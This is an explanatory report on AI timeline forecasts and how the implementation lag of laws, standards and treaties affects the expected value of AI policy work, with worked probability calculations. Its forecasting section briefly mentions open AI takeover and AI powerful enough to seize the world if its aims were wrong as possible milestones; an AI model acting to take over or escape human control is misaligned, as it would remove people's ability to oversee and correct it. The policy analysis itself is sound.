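# How AI timeline forecasts bear on the value of regulatory and policy work

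## What do AI timelines forecast, and why would they matter to policy work?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing all office work better than people. Researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters publish timelines that differ by decades. Policy work is effort to shape what governments and AI companies require or do, whether by drafting a law, building an agency or persuading a company to change its own rules. Much of this work produces benefits only years after it begins, so its value depends partly on when AI reaches the milestone.

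If a law takes seven years from first draft to changing what a company does, one begun at the end of 2026 will have its effect at the end of 2033. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If it does, the law will come about six years after the AI. The median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked. If machines reach that level in 2047, the law will have been in force for about thirteen years, with time to amend it more than once, but legislators have to vote without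 knowing which forecast is closer to the truth.

Beliefs about how soon advanced AI will arrive change what policies people recommend. Sarma and colleagues report that players in 2024 wargames gave very different policy advice depending on how they defined advanced AI and how long they thought they had.

### The milestone

AI timelines differ in which event they forecast. The blogger Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists several events people may be forecasting: an AI with some particular ability, an effect in the physical world, AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, open takeover by AI systems, and human extinction. The earliest of these could come years before the latest, and some may never happen.

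Sarma and colleagues sort the less dramatic milestones into three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then companies put it into widely used products. Finally, it measurably changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, though software spreads much faster than wiring. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because they are forecasting different stages. The stage matters a good deal for policy, because rules on AI that can help design pathogens have to be ready when the capability exists, while unemployment insurance has to be ready when people lose work.

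Forecasters use the same labels for different events. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as people, but one forecaster compares the AI with a typical worker and another with the best expert in each field. Definitions of "transformative AI" also vary. One common definition requires a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, instead requires a system that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and is powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were wrong. He chose that threshold for planning, because projects that mature after it is reached are likely to be badly disrupted.

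A forecast date can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median answer, as Sarma and colleagues report it, gave even odds by 2047. For the "full automation of labour" the median was 2116. Part of this 69-year gap makes sense, because full automation requires employers to adopt the machines after engineers build them. But that is a long time for employers not to use a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a worker, and Sarma and colleagues also list the gap among the effects of question framing. Slow adoption and framing probably both contribute. Anyone who quotes a single date from this survey as the experts' forecast is choosing between 2047 and 2116, often without noticing.

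### Reading a distribution

A careful forecast spreads probability over many years. Forecasters usually summarise it with a median, a mode and an 80% interval. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The mode is the most likely year. The 80% interval is a range of years, with a 10% chance that the event happens earlier and a 10% chance that it happens later or never.

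For example, earlier in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, published a probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's Forethought essay examines this forecast. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. The median is later than the peak because the distribution has a long right tail. Such AI could arrive very late, but it can't arrive in the past.

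The same forecast gives the milestone a 28% chance of falling in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. So a forecaster famous for short timelines still left a 37% chance that the milestone would fall after January 2033, which is a large chance that even a slow law would have time to take effect first.

Some public disagreements about timelines arise because people are describing different parts of the same probability distribution. Ord points out that "AI could transform the world within a few years" and "it will more likely take ten or twenty" are both true on his own distribution. Similar confusion arose over *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about an AI takeoff in that year, because many readers took the title for a prediction. The writers later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely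 year and that their medians were somewhat later. Three of them gave their medians as 2028, 2031 and 2031 in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Kokotajlo revised his curve before the year ended. On 5 November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published the findings of four researchers who had spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. They estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, moved their forecasts much earlier. The table compares the new dates with the other main forecasts.

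| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | When made, and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 | November 2026; assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
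| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | AGI by the site's own test, an easier one than many definitions | Median about 2033 | Early 2026 |
| Ord, in Forethought | Transformative AI, as he defines it | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 | 2023 |
| AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 | 2023 |

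The conditions attached to a forecast are easy to overlook, but they change its meaning. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100, and a median arrival date of 2050 if it does. The forecaster then gives only a 40% chance (half of 80%) that AGI will arrive by 2050, so the unconditional median is later. The 2027 forecast has a different kind of condition, which is that there is no deliberate slowdown. Policy work might bring about such a slowdown, so the 2027 date applies only if that work fails or nobody tries it.

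Forecasts of near dates rest on evidence that few people can inspect. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important data as proprietary. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

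Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up, but three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their model gave a figure that high less than a 4% chance. They have not determined why the model failed. Their earliest median for the superhuman AI researcher, February 2027, comes from keeping only the model runs that match the new estimate. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Zvi thinks the shift is in the right direction but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

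### How the dates have moved

Over several years, forecasts from nearly every method have moved to earlier dates. The Metaculus median went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In a single year, the AI Impacts survey's date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and its date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which compared the computing power available for AI with estimates of what the human brain uses, gave a median of about 2050; later analyses that put newer trends into such models give dates near 2030. Sarma and colleagues treat the shared direction as real evidence and the individual dates as weak evidence, which seems right.

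Forecasts move in a much less orderly way over months. Later in 2025 the three *AI 2027* forecasters pushed their medians back to 2030, 2035 and 2033, as they explained in Asterisk. By April 2026 their dates were moving earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder", AI that a company would keep rather than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Timelines shortened slightly again in August and by a large amount in November. Someone who began drafting a seven-year law when *AI 2027* came out would have seen the same forecasters move their dates later and then earlier within two years.

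### Why nobody can score them yet

AGI has not arrived on any of the demanding definitions above, so forecasts of its date can't yet be compared with the actual date, the way weather forecasts can be compared with the next day's weather. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older AI timeline predictions, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. Forecasters who do well on short-term, well-specified questions may not do as well on a vague question about events decades away.

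Each method also has a weakness. Surveys rely on AI experts who have no track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, and respondents have tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were asked. Forecasting sites need a test that someone can check, so they forecast a narrower milestone, which probably makes their dates earlier. Models based on computing power depend on estimates of how much computation the brain performs, which differ by orders of magnitude, and trend extrapolations assume that the trend will continue.

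People can check timeline forecasts only against progress so far, and the results depend on whose forecast they pick. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting geopolitics, had greatly underestimated the pace of progress. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The two findings are consistent because *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than almost everyone else did.

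Many forecasts of short timelines extend METR's chart of how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete. Naam disputes this measure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares such projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where work is messier, and finds that the tasks AI completes there are far shorter. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. His objection most weakens forecasts that use benchmark scores to predict the automation of real research. It is less of a problem for Todd's finding that most forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress.

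Policymakers also need conditional forecasts, which hardly exist. These compare the chance of an event if a law passes with the chance if it does not. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can tell little about whether a given law would change that chance. AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, but such systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

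### The kinds of policy work

Policy measures differ in who has to agree to them, and so in how exposed they are to an early date. Roughly from the fewest consents to the most, they are:

- Company rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a framework that tightens safeguards when a model shows a specified dangerous ability. Outside inspection, such as METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, also depends for now on company policy.
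- Field-building: training people, founding organisations, starting new areas of research. It needs no legislator's consent, but Ord counts much of it among the work that takes five years or more to pay off.
- Voluntary agreements among companies, or between companies and a government, for example on independent audits.
- Standards and evaluations, meaning shared tests of what a model can do and how safe it is. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation work on these.
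- Government capacity: technical staff, access to the most advanced systems, and the means to follow what AI companies are doing.
- Disclosure laws, which require developers to publish their safety measures, admit auditors or leave whistleblowers unpunished.
- Economic adjustment, such as unemployment insurance, retraining and benefits that follow a worker between jobs.
- Binding limits on development, from a required safety standard to a pause. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause to come first and an international agreement to follow.
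- International arrangements, which run from talks in bodies such as the G7 to a treaty with inspections, where rival governments must consent and each will want to check that the others comply.

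## How long does regulation take to have an effect?

A policy has an effect when it changes what someone does, which can be years after a legislature votes for it. The implementation lag is the whole wait, from the start of work on the policy until behaviour changes. For a law it usually has six stages:

1. Getting on the agenda. Officials have to notice a problem and decide that it needs a law, and the evidence can be slow to reach them. When robots take over the carrying in a warehouse, for example, the people who pick and pack keep their jobs, so employment statistics show no change.
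2. Enactment. Legislators have to agree on a text, and in many systems a president or governor can veto it.
3. Detailed rules and technical standards. A law often states only an aim, such as managing risk well. An agency or standards body then has to work out what a company must do to meet it, usually after consulting everyone affected.
4. Date of application. Legislators give companies time to prepare, and they can postpone the date if the rules, the regulators or the companies aren't ready.
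5. Enforcement. Governments have to appoint a regulator, give it staff and legal powers, and defend its decisions in court.
6. Changed behaviour. Companies have to redesign products, write procedures and train people. Some do this early, and some wait until a regulator comes after them.

How long a policy took depends on which event marks the end of the wait. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), the source of the warehouse example, measures the time until a government changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, or delivers money or other support. Announcements and consultations don't count. This is a sensible test, but it can still underestimate the delay, because companies can ignore an obligation that nobody enforces.

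*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 29 European experts questioned in 2024, most of them from universities, think tanks and EU institutions. They largely agreed that whether AI regulation keeps working as the technology changes will depend more on how it is implemented and enforced than on its scope or technical details. The panel was small and included almost nobody from industry, but what has happened to the EU's AI Act since then supports their opinion.

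Public records show when a rule was proposed and when it began to apply much more reliably than they show when the problem reached the agenda or when companies changed their behavior. A lag measured from proposal to application usually leaves out the time before the proposal and the time companies take to change after the rule applies.

Laws that take several years to enact have trouble keeping up with the technology they regulate, because it keeps changing in the meantime. Scholars call this the pacing problem. Ojanen and colleagues pair it with the Collingridge dilemma: people can't foresee a technology's risks well until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to regulate. Both problems affected the AI Act. The European Commission proposed it 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the draft had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Legislators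 added one during the negotiations, but they might not have done so if the process had been faster.

### The European Union's AI Act

The Act's heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for purposes such as biometric identification or hiring. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

| Step | Date | Time since proposal |
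|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Duties begin for high-risk uses | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties begin for high-risk AI in products | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 | 7 years 3 months |

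Legislators took three years and three months to pass the EU AI Act, and the last of its high-risk duties will begin four years after that, so more than half of the longest lag comes after enactment. Developers of general-purpose models had legal duties from August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the later dates. In its recitals, the opening paragraphs that give the reasons for the law, EU legislators cited late technical standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. They wrote that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much.

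A technical standard could delay an EU product law because companies rely on standards to show that they comply. For example, the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to have a quality management system but leaves much of the detail to a standard. As the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* explains, a system that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A company can comply without the standard, but it must then make its own case that it has read the law correctly. Large companies can pay lawyers to do that, but small ones mostly need the standard.

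The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to start writing standards for the EU AI Act in 2023, before the Act had passed. They published one on quality management in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It is the first of a planned series. A standard has no special legal effect until the Commission has checked it against the Act and listed it (European Commission, *General FAQ*). The listing took effect on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026), more than three years after the request and ten weeks after the Act's high-risk duties had been due to begin.

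Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and writes about AI standards, gives several causes. The standards were complex, and the bodies writing them had few resources. The committee was one of the largest and most diverse in the history of European standards, and it had to reach consensus. Some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work that the committee could adapt. In a later post, Smith adds that experts fought over working methods and who could take part.

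The standards bodies eventually sped up, partly by postponing corrections. If national members responded favourably to a draft in the consultation round, the bodies could publish it without the usual final vote, and any comments would have to wait for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this measure as exceptional and temporary. The bodies also gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group, which several committee members warned could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

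Like the standards, the Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk was late. The Commission missed a deadline of 2 February 2026, its second missed deadline, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Several member states had not yet named the bodies that would enforce the rules. A company trying to comply in spring 2026 might not have known whether the law covered its product, what the law required, or whom to ask.

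EU legislators can move much faster than the AI Act's history suggests. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first draft of the Omnibus, dates from 19 November 2025. The final law entered into force eight months later, on 27 July 2026. Legislators had a fixed deadline, because the high-risk duties would have applied six days after that. The urgency was mostly about postponing rules, but the Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, so a new protection can pass just as quickly.

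### State laws in America

American states have taken much less time, though they have required less. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Its sponsor introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He then convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. A California State Assembly analysis describes the successor bill, SB 53, as much narrower and "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool.

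California's SB 53 moved quickly, entering the Senate on 7 January 2025, passing both houses by 12 September and becoming law on 29 September, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists its main requirements: the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. These requirements took effect on 1 January 2026.

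New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. Both resemble the California law (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026), but the Illinois law also requires independent audits.

| Law | Introduction | Governor's decision | Application | Lag from introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Veto, September 2024 | Never | |
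| California SB 53 | January 2025 | Signature, September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | Signature, December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois SB 315, company disclosure statements | January 2025 | Signature, July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 23 months |
| Illinois SB 315, safety frameworks and audits | January 2025 | Signature, July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 35 months |

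Counting from a bill's introduction can understate or overstate how long regulation takes. California's 12 months leave out SB 1047, the earlier bill that was vetoed. Counting from that bill, the state took 23 months to get a weaker law. Illinois's 35 months probably overstate the time spent on AI. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the bill, titled "BUSINESS-TECH", sat untouched from April 2025 to May 2026. An amendment filed on 11 May 2026 seems to have added the AI text, and the bill passed both houses 18 days later. If so, the audit duty takes about 20 months to go from first text to application, almost all of it after the vote.

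The states could move quickly partly because their laws don't depend on a standards committee. Instead, each developer writes its own framework and has to follow it. This avoids the wait for standards that held up the AI Act, but it also lets each company decide much of what its framework requires.

Audits need more preparation. An Illinois auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and no financial interest in the developer. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have run a formal audit. This scarcity makes a late start date easier to defend. But the audits begin on 1 January 2028, when the period in Lifland and colleagues' 35–65% forecast ends, and the public will see no results until the first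 auditors finish and the companies publish their reports.

States can also delay the dates when their laws take effect. In 2025, Newsom signed a bill delaying the California AI Transparency Act, a separate law that was due to take effect in January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025).

### Rules and treaties outside AI

AI laws are too new to give a reliable average, so it helps to look at older kinds of regulation. One of the best measurements comes from *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It covers 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010, and measures the time from when OSHA publicly signalled that it had begun work on each standard to when it published the final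 rule. Congress had created OSHA and given it its powers years earlier, so the figures cover only the third stage of the lag, the writing of detailed rules.

OSHA took an average of 93 months, or seven years and nine months, to issue a rule. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest about 19 years. On average, 54 of the 93 months passed before OSHA published a proposal.

Much of that early time goes into analysis. OSHA has to show that a standard is technically and economically feasible, industry by industry. Its staff collect data at workplaces, but only where employers let them in. Surveying an industry requires approval, which takes at least a year. After proposing a standard, OSHA holds public hearings, where a judge may let opponents cross-examine witnesses, and it may then face lawsuits. Experts and officials told GAO that changing priorities also delayed rules, because OSHA moved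 staff from one standard to another.

The average leaves out unfinished standards. OSHA had been working on a rule for silica dust since 1997 and still hadn't finished it when GAO reported in 2012.

Moving quickly carried a risk, but taking longer didn't guarantee that a standard would survive. Two health standards in the study did not survive at all. A court struck down the 15-month standard, which updated limits on workers' exposure to hundreds of substances, and Congress cancelled a rule on ergonomics that had taken more than eight years.

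Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking. Congress or the courts set time frames for 9 of the 58 standards, and OSHA finished those in 55 months on average, while the other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. Some of the difference may come from which rules received deadlines, and Congress also waived procedural steps for at least three of the nine. Still, the gap is nearly four years. The AI Act's standards also had a deadline, but legislators moved it as it approached.

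OSHA is unusually slow at issuing rules. It took about 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, which would put the EPA's average at around five years. Other federal agencies were faster still. A regulator of advanced AI would also deal with only a handful of companies, while OSHA has to study nearly every industry in the country. However, OSHA's slowest rule, which took 19 years, covered scaffolding, which changed little in that time. An AI rule that took even five years would describe systems that nobody used any more.

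Major European digital laws give a second comparison. The Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation in January 2012. It entered into force in May 2016 and applied from May 2018, six years and four months after the proposal. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, took three years and two months from proposal to application, from December 2020 to February 2024. The AI Act's time to enactment falls between the two, but its last high-risk duties will take longer to apply than either law's did. These three laws are a reasonable guide to how long another large and controversial law would take, though they aren't a fair sample of EU legislation as a whole.

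Treaties vary even more. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain refrigerants and aerosol gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits these gases, in September 1987, and it entered into force 16 months later, in January 1989. Most of the 15 years went into establishing the problem and agreeing to act. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and still isn't in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. An AI treaty that required ratification by every leading AI power would run the same risk.

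### Faster instruments

Governments can act within weeks when they already have the legal power. The United States announced controls on exports of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022, and all of them had taken effect within two weeks. The government can issue export rules without the public consultation that most American regulations need. It can also withdraw them easily. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, and in May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was scrapping the rule. Export controls address only part of the problem, because they can keep chips out of a country but don't set rules for how American developers test their models.

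Executive orders are similarly quick and fragile. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI led to a requirement that developers of the largest models report to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than 15 months later. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier AI safety. Latham & Watkins describes the order's government review process for new models as voluntary. A president can create such a process without Congress, but developers can decline to take part.

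OSHA has an emergency power to issue a temporary standard without the usual process if it can show that workers face grave danger. GAO found that, as of 2012, the agency had not used this power since 1983, because it struggled to assemble the evidence the law requires. In November 2021, during the Covid pandemic, OSHA used it to require large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested, but the Supreme Court blocked the rule in January 2022. A general emergency power may therefore be of little use against harms that haven't happened yet, and most of the serious risks from advanced AI would look that way to a court.

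Voluntary codes avoid the courts because they have little legal force. Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models between September 2024 and July 2025, far faster than any of the technical standards. Developers can use it to show they meet their duties under the Act, but nobody has to sign it, and Meta refused. The Omnibus recitals describe such codes as having "limited legal effect", and the new law removed the Commission's power to approve them by a formal legal act.

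These instruments are fast because fewer people have to agree to them, but that also makes them easier to undo. Statutory deadlines are a partial exception. They sped up OSHA's work and still produced ordinary, binding rules, but a legislature has to pass the statute first.

### Do companies act before the date?

If companies changed their behaviour as soon as a law looked likely, the real lag would be much shorter than the dates above suggest. The evidence that AI companies do this is mostly indirect.

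Several leading developers had safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, five months before SB 1047 was introduced. It's hard to credit the later laws with these frameworks, since legislators largely wrote existing practice into law. But the laws do limit a company's freedom to drop the practice. In Illinois, for example, a large developer will have to follow its published framework and justify any material change within 30 days. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply in California and New York to need no significant new spending on the Illinois law for more than a year, so the law will probably change little at those companies until the audits begin.

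The same law firm urges developers to start looking for auditors now and to document their internal controls before 2028. Developers have good reason to start early because the pool of qualified auditors is small, though the firm's advice doesn't prove that its clients follow it.

A date of application can also give companies a reason to release a product before the deadline and then avoid improving it much. Under the Omnibus, a company that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design stays unchanged. Companies probably can't leave fast-moving AI products unchanged for long, so this matters more for AI inside medical devices and other slow-changing equipment.

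Postponing a rule weakens companies' reason to prepare for it. A company that got ready for August 2026 paid for compliance 16 months before it had to, while a competitor that waited saved the money. Compliance managers who saw that may treat the next date as provisional too. For most AI rules, the date the rule applies, plus some time for enforcement, is a better estimate of when behaviour will change than the date of the vote.

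### Typical lags

The ranges below are rough, and most rest on only a few cases. They run from the first formal step until a measure applies or, for agency rules, until publication. They don't include the years it can take to get a problem on the agenda.

| Instrument | Typical lag | Example | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Days to weeks | US chip controls, 2022 | Covers trade only; easy to withdraw |
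| Executive order | Days to months | US orders of 2023 and 2026 | A later president can revoke it; new duties need existing legal powers |
| Voluntary code | Under a year to draft | EU code for general-purpose models | Companies can refuse to sign |
| State disclosure law | 1 to 2 years | California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Developers write their own frameworks |
| State audit requirement | About 2 to 3 years | Illinois SB 315 | Few qualified auditors |
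| European technical standard | More than 3 years | EN 18286, on quality management | Needs consensus, then the Commission's approval |
| US federal agency rule | About 5 to 8 years on average; from 15 months to 19 years at OSHA | Workplace-safety standards | Needs an existing statute; courts can strike it down |
| Major EU digital law | 3 to 7 years | Digital Services Act, AI Act | Legislators can postpone its duties |
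| Treaty | 1 year to several decades after signature | Montreal Protocol, nuclear test ban | One missing ratification can block it |

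## How does the expected date change the value of a slow policy?

Suppose a policy does nothing until its implementation lag ends, and is worth nothing if AI reaches the milestone before then. Both assumptions are too strict, but they give a simple first estimate. Call the time until the milestone T and the lag L. Someone who knows what the policy would be worth with plenty of time can multiply that value by the chance that T is longer than L:

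expected value = value with plenty of time × P(T > L)

P(T > L) is the chance of being in time.

Toby Ord does this calculation for a book in his Forethought essay. After his last book, he thought the critical moment was too close for him to write another. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have real impact, including planning, finding a publisher, writing, publication and a year or more to influence anyone. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a new book would keep about 80% of the value he would otherwise expect. He now thinks he gave too much weight to the argument against writing one. On his forecast, a law that takes five years to have an effect would also keep about 80% of its value.

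A loss of that size changes a decision only if the alternatives were close. Ord told Rob Wiblin, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but that this wouldn't matter much if the project had 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative. Even with a 50% loss, the project is still the better choice if it was more than twice as good as one that pays off immediately. In his essay, Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for timelines. He offers no data for this, and he was discussing careers and projects in general, not laws.

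### Why the median isn't enough

Ord's median is about 12 years away, so on his forecast a law that takes 11 years and one that takes 13 both have roughly an even chance of being in time. A common shortcut is to treat a policy as worthwhile only if it will take effect before the median year. This would give the 11-year law full value and the 13-year law none, as if the first were certain to be in time and the second certain to be late.

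The shortcut also ignores how spread out a forecast is. Someone could share Ord's median of 2038 but be certain that the milestone will fall between 2036 and 2040. A law that takes five years would then be sure to be in time, whereas under Ord's forecast it has an 80% chance.

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, works through a case from policy careers. A student is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make each later year of work 40% more effective. Suppose transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the median in the example. Someone who skips the degree gets seven years of work before then. Someone who takes it gets five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is also worth seven, so the choices tie. But if the milestone comes at the end of 2028, the student with the degree has done no useful work at all, and if it comes at the end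 of 2036 the degree is ahead by 11.2 to 10. When tlevin weights the possible dates by their probabilities, the degree wins slightly. The median had hidden both the risk and the benefit.

### Laws and presidential terms

Kokotajlo's forecast as it stood in March 2026, which Ord breaks down by American presidential term, makes the calculation easy to apply to laws.

| Law in force by | Chance that the milestone comes first | Chance of being in time |
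|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 28% | 72% |
| January 2033 | 28% + 35% = 63% | 37% |
| January 2037 | 63% + 13% = 76% | 24% |

Delaying a law from January 2029 to January 2033 cuts its chance of being in time roughly in half. Another four years of delay lowers that chance by only 13 percentage points, about a third of what is left. Delay lowers the chance most when it spans the years in which the forecaster thinks the milestone is most likely.

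On these figures, a law that takes seven years to complete and is begun at the end of 2026 has a little under a 37% chance of being ready in time. That may be enough to justify working on an important law. The law would have looked hopeless if we had only Kokotajlo's 2030 median.

These numbers went out of date quickly. The Illinois audit requirement applies from 1 January 2028. Its chance of being in time was at least 72% on the March figures, but is 35–65% on the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues. The requirement's expected value fell even though Illinois hadn't changed the date.

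Forecasts like these can also understate the time available, because the AI Futures Project now assumes that no government acts to slow AI down. A legislator needs the overall chance that a law will be in time, including futures in which somebody does slow AI down. Suppose the chance is 37% without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to guarantee that the law is in time. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 37% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 50%.

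### Two forecasters compared

Suppose one forecaster's median estimate for the milestone is 4 years from now and another's is 24. Each thinks the chance of it arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, is the same every year. That chance is about 16% for the first forecaster and about 3% for the second.

With a constant yearly chance, the probability that the milestone still hasn't arrived halves every time a median's worth of years goes by. It is a half after one median and a quarter after two. For a lag of L years, the chance of being in time is therefore

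P(T > L) = 2^(−L/median)

| Lag | Example from existing laws | Median of 4 years | Median of 24 years | Second chance divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | California SB 53 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | Illinois audits | 0.59 | 0.92 | 1.5 |
| 7 years | AI Act, high-risk products | 0.30 | 0.82 | 2.7 |

The forecasters' medians are 20 years apart, yet they value a one-year measure almost equally. They differ much more about a seven-year law, which the second forecaster thinks is nearly three times as likely to be in time as the first does. Ord's interview with Wiblin includes a comparison with a town near a volcano. If the volcano might erupt within a year, the town needs an evacuation plan, because it can't finish earthworks to divert the lava by then. The evacuation plan is useful whenever the eruption comes, but the value of the earthworks depends heavily on the date.

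The table also shows how much better a slow law has to be to justify its delay. If officials can pursue either a one-year measure or a seven-year law, the first forecaster should choose the law only if, once in force, it would do at least 2.8 times as much good as the measure (0.84 divided by 0.30). For the second forecaster, 1.2 times as much is enough. If the law would do five times as much good, both should choose it.

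EU legislators postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses by 16 months. Under the first forecast, a delay of that length removes about 21% of a policy's expected value, however long the policy was already going to take. Under the second, it removes about 4%. Legislators who think advanced AI is decades away would therefore see little loss in a delay that someone with a four-year median would consider large.

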